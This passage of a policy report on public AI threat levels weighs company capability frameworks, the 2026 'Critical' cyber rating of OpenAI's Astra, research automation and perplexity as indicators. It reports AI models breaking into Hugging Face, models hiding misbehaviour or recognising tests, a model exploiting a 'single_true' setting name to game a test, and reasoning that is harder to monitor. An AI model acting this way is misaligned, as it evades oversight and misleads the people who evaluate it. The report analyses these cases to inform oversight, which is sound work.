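The opposite error, a level that is too low, is more dangerous. Concealment is a criterion for level 4, but people can only record concealment that has failed. Suppose AI agents misbehave 100 times a year and hide it 90 percent of the time, so investigators find 10 cases. If the agents get better at hiding and succeed 99 percent of the time, investigators find only one. The level might then drop from 3 to 2, even though the agents misbehave as often as before. It could also drop if models recognise tests and behave better during them. Verma argues that the ability to detect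 loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If that is right, a low level is weak reassurance, and the publisher should state alongside it how good the monitoring is.

Companies that keep few records also help keep the warning level low. A publisher could partly correct for this by not lowering the level when companies stop reporting.

The top two levels of the scale come too late to prompt preparation. By the framework's own definitions, level 4 begins around the point where ordinary intervention may stop working, and level 5 describes a disaster already under way. Officials would therefore need to prepare before level 4. Gradual loss of control makes this harder because, as Stix and colleagues point out, the moment when people lost control may be hard to identify, and the damage may come much later.

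Most preparation therefore has to happen at levels 2 and 3, but the paper doesn't attach specific actions to them and leaves practical measures to later publications. The scale would be more useful if level 3 required companies to start precautions that take time, such as physically separating test systems from the internet and rehearsing emergency plans. Those precautions cost relatively little if the alarm is false, and a company may not have time to start them at level 4.

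## What do AI companies' own danger levels tell outsiders?

AI companies build their own scales around required actions, which the loss-of-control levels in the previous section lack. A company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous (a capability threshold), tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. Companies write these thresholds mainly to guide their own decisions about training and release, but journalists and officials also treat them as danger levels because there is no agreed public alternative.

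### How the schemes work

| Publisher | Grades | What a grade describes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | What a model could do without safeguards | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Anthropic | Numbered AI Safety Levels, plus risk reports | How strongly the company protects a model | The level is itself a set of precautions |
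| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, with an earlier alert | What a model could do without safeguards | More testing after an alert, and a safety review before release once a model reaches a level |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Green, yellow and red zones | How close a model is to an intolerable outcome | Restricted release in yellow, suspended work in red |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines a High model as one that would significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical model as one that would create an unprecedented one. In biology, for example, a High model could help somebody with basic training make a known weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert design a new weapon. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave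 injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. Each model got one score before safeguards and another after them. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. The 2025 revision removed the two lower levels because they played no part in OpenAI's decisions. It also replaced the second score with a report on the safeguards, which an internal advisory group uses to judge whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The revision also dropped persuasion, one of the original categories.

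*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the lower levels because they help people compare models. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a model rated below High is just below or far below. The loss of the second score, which rated a model with its safeguards in place, matters more. Under the old scheme, people might have read that a model was critical before safeguards and medium after them. Now they read that it is Critical and that OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

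Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels. Since 2024 the numbers have referred to sets of safeguards, so they are closer to response levels than threat levels. Level 3, for example, requires filters that block help with biological and similar weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, relies less on the numbers and more on risk reports, which the company plans to publish every three to six months. The reports are meant to explain how the models' abilities, the ways the models could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and to assess the overall risk.

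A risk report comes closer to what the public wants to know than a capability rating does, because it can account for a model's tendencies and safeguards. But Anthropic has so far expressed its conclusions mostly in words rather than numbers. In a 2025 pilot report, it judged the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage to be very low but not completely negligible. A reader could take that to mean one in a thousand or one in a million.

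Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each of its tests has an alert score, which is meant to be low enough to leave time for preparation before a model reaches the level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, although Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The alert is a useful intermediate grade, but the name "critical" is confusing because Google applies it even to its lower thresholds, some of which are roughly comparable to OpenAI's High.

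The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. A red line marks an outcome that the two organisations consider intolerable, and a yellow line is an early warning of it. Developers can release a model below the yellow line with routine precautions. The laboratory's own tests that month found that no leading model had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Outsiders can easily follow a colour for each danger, but the colours depend on where the testers drew the lines.

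### The case of Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. In cybersecurity, a model meets that threshold if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many real-world critical systems that have been hardened (deliberately strengthened against attack) and turn those flaws into working attacks, known as zero-day exploits. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

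On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. It based that conclusion on a few days of tests and on experts' assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Other internal work could continue while OpenAI monitored the model's written reasoning for signs of risky behaviour.

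Some of that summer's pauses had a different cause. After other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, for two weeks. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the pause affected its training too. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting for more secure systems. It estimated that monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

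OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical, and two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence is strong, but the rating still required judgement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave the model a goal, source code and common research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, the model had broken through the protections of a copy of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, the model turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

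Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems without giving a number, and the trials OpenAI describes in most detail involve one browser and one operating system. Another company might have rated Astra only High on the same results, though the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks later supported OpenAI's rating.

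The public could use Astra from 3 September, but not its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI gave those first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to verified defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the limits would stop some legitimate work on fixing weaknesses. The safeguards could also interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

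Outsiders had no published standard for checking those safeguards. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI described its new controls in some detail, but it decided what would be enough for a Critical model while preparing to release one.

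### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

In August OpenAI could not show that Astra was below the Critical threshold, and in September it concluded that Astra was above it. These are different findings because testers need good evidence that a model lacks an ability before they rule a level out, and good evidence that it has the ability before they say it has reached that level.

Suppose a company rules out a danger level only when it is at least 95 percent sure that a model falls short, and declares the level reached only when it is at least 90 percent sure that the model qualifies. The company would say it "cannot rule out" the level for a model with a 6 percent chance of reaching it, and would say the same for a model with an 89 percent chance. OpenAI publishes neither threshold, so in August outsiders knew only that the chance was too high for the company to dismiss.

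News reports can blur the distinction between a preliminary finding and a classification. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the August finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) also treated the rating as a possibility, but said OpenAI had not specified which of the two conditions Astra had met, when OpenAI had not yet established that Astra met either.

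A company that can't rule out a level may apply that level's safeguards, which makes the rating precautionary. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its level 3 safeguards. It could no longer clearly show that the model couldn't significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, though it had not determined that the model could. Shanghai AI Laboratory similarly couldn't rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

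Astra has a precautionary rating too. OpenAI treats it as High in biology because it passed the warning score on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. One of the three was a set of 60 multiple-choice questions with a warning score of 80 percent. Astra got 63 percent, but it refused to answer many questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90 percent.

That is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, since somebody might later get around its refusals. But it can make a model trained to refuse more questions look more capable. OpenAI attributed most of the jump in some scores to safety training, and it suspects that two of the four tests have become too easy to be informative. Further laboratory studies might change the rating.

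The same document therefore reports "Critical" for cybersecurity as a finding and "High" for biology as a precaution. Readers who see only the two ratings would probably assume that the evidence for both was equally firm. A public scale could avoid this by labeling such a rating "precautionary" and stating what evidence would confirm it or justify removing it. Without that statement, a precautionary rating could last indefinitely. OpenAI first gave a model a precautionary High rating in biology in July 2025, and it was still using one for Astra more than a year later.

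### Two meanings of "critical"

OpenAI's Critical cyber rating means that a model has a certain ability. It is not a forecast of whether or when anyone will use that ability, unlike Britain's critical terrorism level, which means that an attack is highly likely in the near future.

The two also change for different reasons. British analysts can lower the terrorism level after arrests, as they did in May 2017. Astra's rating depends on what the model can do, so arrests wouldn't lower it. The rating would also stay the same if every hospital fixed its software, or if a war gave thousands of hackers a new reason to attack.

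The expected responses differ just as much. At the critical threat level, the British government may put soldiers on guard duty. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it added safeguards and released the model two days later. That can be reasonable if the safeguards work, because OpenAI's rating describes a dangerous ability, not an imminent attack.

Axios wrote that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI uses the term for the model's capability. People could easily confuse the two, so a national AI scale should probably avoid the word "critical", or at least never copy a company's rating into a public level.

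### From one model's rating to the risk for society

Astra's test results show that the rating reveals little about what an ordinary user can do with the model. One set of tasks in the system card required a proof of concept, a small working attack that shows a flaw is real.

| Model | Rating | Attacks built with ordinary access | Attacks built with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 5% | 90% |
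| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 2.4% | 92% |

Astra has the higher danger rating, but with ordinary access it completed about half as many of these tasks as Sol. Access made far more difference than the rating did. These figures don't show what a determined criminal could get by tricking the models. OpenAI also tested such tricks and found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, while Sol refused only 59 percent.

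The rating also leaves out how a model tends to behave. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set its models very hard hacking exercises and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, which had the lower danger rating, went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that an absence of failures in such tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable, partly because models may recognise a test.

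Astra could still be dangerous. Its greater ability would matter a great deal if thieves stole the model or users found a reliable way past its refusals. The system card also reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol, which could make misbehaviour harder to catch. But the risk depends on how likely those failures are, and the "Critical" rating doesn't include an estimate of that.

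Astra's rating also wouldn't change if five more developers released equally capable models, although criminals would then have five more sets of safeguards to test for weaknesses. OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its own safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker ones, so the same rating could come with less protection than before. The company can do this only if it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it has to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

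Some developers publish no ratings. Six companies, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, promised safety frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published them when researchers checked. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. Anyone setting a public threat level from company ratings would have to treat the danger of these developers' models as unknown rather than assume they are safe.

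### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. They did the study at SaferAI, a French non-profit. Their 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for decisions. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion.

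Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, and OpenAI was second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Many of the gaps are therefore not technically hard to close.

The weakest area was risk analysis, which includes thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI gives figures for severe harm but doesn't state what probability of that harm it would accept. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, has a numerical guideline for the chance of a large radioactive release.

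The frameworks also leave important decisions open. Many companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who could veto a release. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to do what it thinks appropriate. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

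This matters more now that laws refer to the frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what would count as a violation is legally unclear. A law like that gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to word them vaguely.

The researchers scored only what companies had written, so xAI got credit for promising to share test results even though it released its Grok 4 model without the document that should have contained them. Companies also got credit for a threshold even if it was too high to be useful. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The version of Anthropic's policy they assessed predates the one it adopted in February 2026. Other groups rank the companies differently, mainly because they also count research and published test results.

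### The companies' case for flexible thresholds

Companies have good reasons not to tie a rating to one test score. A rule that did so mechanically would be precise, but it would sometimes give the wrong rating. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model had memorized some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. On a retired biology test, some versions of the model worked out that each question had only one right answer because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name.

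OpenAI therefore sets warning scores in advance but makes the final decision on all the evidence, including how trustworthy each test is. This can make a company more cautious, because OpenAI can start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has. In Astra's case, the company had 25 days to do this between the August warning and the September rating, while a strict rule might have required nothing until the rating.

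Competition is a more controversial reason. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell short, but version 3 weakened that commitment. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That could well be true, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, their thresholds won't restrain any of them. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively as a result.

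The assessment partly supports the companies on measurement. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still score only 39 percent for risk analysis, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. But it would score 75 percent for governance, where the median score is 20. Uncertainty about AI may excuse a threshold without a number, but it doesn't explain why most companies haven't named a senior person responsible for risk.

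Companies could keep their flexibility and still give outsiders something to check. They could remain free to rate a model higher than its test scores suggest, as OpenAI did with biology, but publish a detailed explanation whenever they rate one lower. They could also give a range, even a wide one, for the risk that remains after safeguards.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published four weeks after Astra's rating, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear companies already use. OpenAI accepts that nobody can yet make equally rigorous arguments for AI. But if companies published their arguments, outsiders could question each step of the reasoning, which they can't do with a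 one-word rating like "Critical".

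## Which indicators should set the level, and how are they combined?

A company's rating mostly describes what one model can do, so a public threat level needs other evidence too. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, written for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), recommends agreeing on warning signs and thresholds in advance. Its list includes computing power, dangerous abilities, expert testimony, cyberattacks, job losses and lawsuits. Job losses and lawsuits can increase without a catastrophe becoming more likely, so they suit a different index. Seven other kinds of indicator are more clearly linked to catastrophic risk.

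| Indicator | What it measures | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model can do harmful tasks, or help people do them | With each new model; trials with human volunteers take longer |
| Task length | The longest tasks a model can usually finish alone | With each new model |
| AI's share of AI research | How much of the developers' own work AI does | Monthly, if companies share their records |
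| Real incidents | Attacks and misbehaviour outside the laboratory | Daily in principle, but only when somebody reports them |
| Strength of safeguards | How well filters and monitors stop harmful actions | Continuously for monitors; weeks for outside attempts to defeat them |
| Computing power | The amount of calculation used in training | After each training run |
| Forecasts | The probabilities that experts or traders give | By the minute for markets; months for surveys |

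### What the indicators show in 2026

A capability test can measure how much a model helps an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model, and testers compare their success rates. In hacking tests, the model can attempt the tasks without novices. OpenAI's Astra solved 38 percent of Irregular's challenges, while its predecessor, Sol, solved 15 percent.

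Such scores stop being informative once models master the test. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam on which the best score rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to about 90 percent in 2025. The practical limit is about 93 percent because some questions contain errors. A threat level that relied on MMLU would barely have moved since then.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long software tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that this length was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That is an eightfold increase in a year instead of a threefold one. But a 50% success rate is enough for a criminal who can try ten times and far too low for a company that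 wants AI to run its payroll. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that capabilities may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Incidents are the most direct evidence, and four companies disclosed or confirmed break-ins by their models in the summer of 2026. This evidence is limited because companies usually describe their own incidents. METR has independently investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, and such an investigation is a better basis for a public threat level than a company's account alone.

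Safeguards are harder to grade. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed the 50 or so most urgent, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. Anthropic could test this by planting harmful actions, and could publish the share that its monitor catches.

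Computing power has become a poor guide, although it looks like the most objective of the seven indicators. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. California's law on advanced AI uses 10²⁶ as its threshold for a "frontier model". A threat level with the same trigger would have missed several of the year's most capable systems, because better training methods now produce much of the improvement that used to require more chips.

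Forecasts are the only forward-looking indicator. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work. But forecasts depend on how the question is worded, as the 77-year gap in the 2017 survey showed. Prediction markets are also poorly suited to the worst outcomes, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity dies out. They work better for nearer events, such as whether a model will pass a given test by June. If forecasters treat the threat level as evidence while their forecasts help set the level, each could push the other up without any new information.

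### AI's share of AI research

Research automation could leave less time to deal with every other danger, and in the autumn of 2026 two leading companies seemed to disagree about its effect.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal records into 542 categories. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and another graded AI's involvement from AL0 (none) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. By this method, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.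 It did none of the work fully autonomously but at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of it.

The rise is striking, but part of it may come from where the AL4 threshold was set. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past it. Claude also graded its own contribution. Anthropic could check the grading by having people regrade a sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's grades.

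Google DeepMind reached a calmer conclusion in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

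Both findings can be true because Anthropic measured who does the work and Google measured how fast its models improve. AI can do a large share of the work without making the team much faster. If AI did 26 percent of a team's work in no time and the other 74 percent took as long as before, the team would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be even smaller if researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments. AI also changes which work people choose to do. One guess, from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers may be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90 percent of their code, because when code is easy to produce, people include a lot that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

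A steady trend could also hide a contribution from AI. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, Google may need AI just to keep up its old pace. The companies may also differ in how well they use their models.

METR examined the pace of AI progress at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff. According to the science communication group Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up in October. If so, AI alone made progress roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early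 Signs* (2026) reports a consistent assessment in Anthropic's August risk report, which said AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR found that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet by itself make major contributions to the most important parts of training.

Google's position has since become less clear. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The situation may have changed in the few weeks since the October report, or his wording may have been looser than the report's. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but this one is a good reason to ask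 for the index again.

The threat level would have depended on the measure chosen. It would have risen in August under a rule that raised it once AI led a quarter of the work at any company, but might still not have risen under a rule that required proof of doubled speed, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below 2. AI's share of the work gives earlier warning, but speed is more informative about the danger, so a publisher should collect both and use the share to trigger a closer look at speed.

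### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that all developers could share. An AI model starts as a system that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

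log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over all tokens

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Its log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss, is about 0.69. Lower values of both are better.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, whether people or AI systems do the research behind it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor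 to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI also published its own figures, which show one problem with using perplexity as an indicator. Perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable, as the blog Don't Worry About the Vase pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Most of that progress came after the text-prediction stage of training. Perplexity then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

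Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after the text-prediction stage. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

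| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A fall in loss is therefore a reason to raise the threat level, but a steady loss doesn't justify leaving it unchanged.

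Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would easily spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. The third objection is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

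The published numbers also can't be compared between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers per-token perplexity. A word that contributes 1.8 to the total loss averages 0.9 over two tokens but 0.6 over three, even though the prediction is equally good. Measuring loss per character on the same text would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble the text fairly easily.

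In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that, among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52 percent as fast (range 35 to 75 percent) as it did among the best open models overall. If the leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a threat level based on perplexity alone would miss about half of the progress.

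Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit, because even an incomplete one would slow development and companies could improve it later. That argument supports using perplexity to slow development more than using it to measure danger. Kaplan would also consider the fully trained model's capability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would place outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures. Lorica similarly thinks that AI's role in building new models and people's ability to monitor them deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. A threat level needs all of these indicators, since perplexity doesn't measure safeguards or show who is using a model.

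### Choosing signs that come early

*Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes a way to choose indicators. Experts agree on the event they want to anticipate and list the abilities that AI would need before it could happen. Together, they then map these abilities, drawing an arrow from each one to every other ability that depends on it. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good "canary", or early warning sign, because progress on it could make several others possible. The paper illustrates the method with harmful uses of language models and with progress towards AI that broadly matches human abilities.

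For AI that does research alone, a map might include writing code, running long experiments, noticing its own mistakes and deciding what to try next. Noticing mistakes would have arrows to most of the others, since long experiments fail if errors build up and a researcher who trusts a wrong result chooses the wrong next step. It would therefore deserve its own test, even though it isn't dangerous in itself. Anthropic already measures the ability to decide what to try next. The Next Web reports that Claude matched human researchers' judgement about the next step at difficult points 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

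The method makes experts explain why a sign matters, which a plain list of benchmarks doesn't. But the map can be wrong, and AI may reach the same result by a route the map doesn't show. If Pachocki is right that better text prediction improves many abilities together, they may also all arrive at about the same time, and the canary would give little warning. A publisher could check the map by recording the order in which new models gain the abilities, and redraw it when a model skips a step.

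### Three rules, three levels

Once analysts have graded the indicators, they need a rule for turning the grades into a level. Suppose they grade each indicator of the danger of losing control of AI from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Capability tests get 4, incidents and AI's share of research get 3, and forecasts and the weakness of safeguards get 2.

| Rule | Level | What it assumes | An easy way to game it |
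|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest grade | 4 | Any one indicator is reliable enough alone | Bring down the one highest grade |
| Take the mean | 2.8 | Good news on one indicator cancels bad news on another | Add indicators that will stay low |
| Take the highest level that at least two indicators reach | 3 | The indicators are independent, and real danger shows up in more than one | Split one indicator into two |

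Taking the mean of the indicators' grades looks the most scientific but is the hardest method to defend. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although nobody has shown that the grades are evenly spaced. Adding two harmless indicators, each graded 1, would lower the mean to 2.3, which rounds to 2 instead of 3, even though the risk would be unchanged.

Taking the highest grade misses the least but gives many false alarms. Suppose each of the five indicators has an independent 10 percent chance of reading too high in any month of a quiet period. At least one will then read too high in 41 percent of months, or about five months a year. At least two will do so in 8 percent, or about one month a year. The third rule therefore looks like a good compromise.

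Its advantage depends on the indicators being independent, and AI indicators often aren't. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's task lengths began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Both measures rely heavily on programming and similar work that a computer can check, so they aren't independent confirmations. If two indicators are always wrong together, requiring both gives no protection against a false alarm. Analysts could also split the capability tests into two nearly identical indicators, both graded 4, and raise the level from 3 to 4 with no new evidence. The publisher should group related measures and count each group once.

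Requiring two indicators can also hide a danger that shows up in only one. A small group that uses AI to make a biological weapon may cause no incidents until it releases the weapon, so capability tests could be the only warning. The rule needs an exception for evidence that experts have agreed in advance to treat as sufficient, such as novices completing most steps of a simulated attack with a model's help.

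All three rules treat the indicators like votes, which is wrong for indicators that should be considered together, such as a model's ability and the strength of its safeguards. Strong safeguards should reduce the danger from an able model, while weak ones matter little if the model can't do much harm. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a working public index, considers both. It scores models on ability and safety in four areas (cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control) and combines the two scores into a risk index for each area. The index covers only models, so it leaves out society's exposure.

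### A separate level for each danger

No rule can combine five grades meaningfully if they concern different dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six dangers on seven characteristics, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether people or AI systems cause it, and whether it follows a direct path. In a biological attack, a malicious person uses a capable model to make and release a disease, so the harm is deliberate and direct. Other disasters can grow out of several minor failures that nobody intended. Tests with novices provide good evidence about the first kind of danger but almost none about the second, for which incident reports and the seven signs of lost control matter more.

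Separate levels would let each danger have its own indicators and rule for combining them. The biological level could follow the highest grade among its indicators, because there may be no second warning. The cyberattack level could require evidence from two indicators, because attacks are frequent enough to leave several kinds of evidence. Officials could also see which ministry needs to act, which they could not learn from a single 3 for "AI". The public would have more to remember, but three or four levels on the same scale are manageable, and weather services already publish separate warnings for wind, snow and floods.

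Research automation doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels because it affects how soon all the dangers could arrive. Faster research could shorten the time between reviews instead of raising every level at once. If analysts normally reassess each danger every six months and AI progress doubles in speed, they would need to reassess every three months to see the same amount of change between reviews.

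## Why is it hard to tell how close a dangerous capability is?

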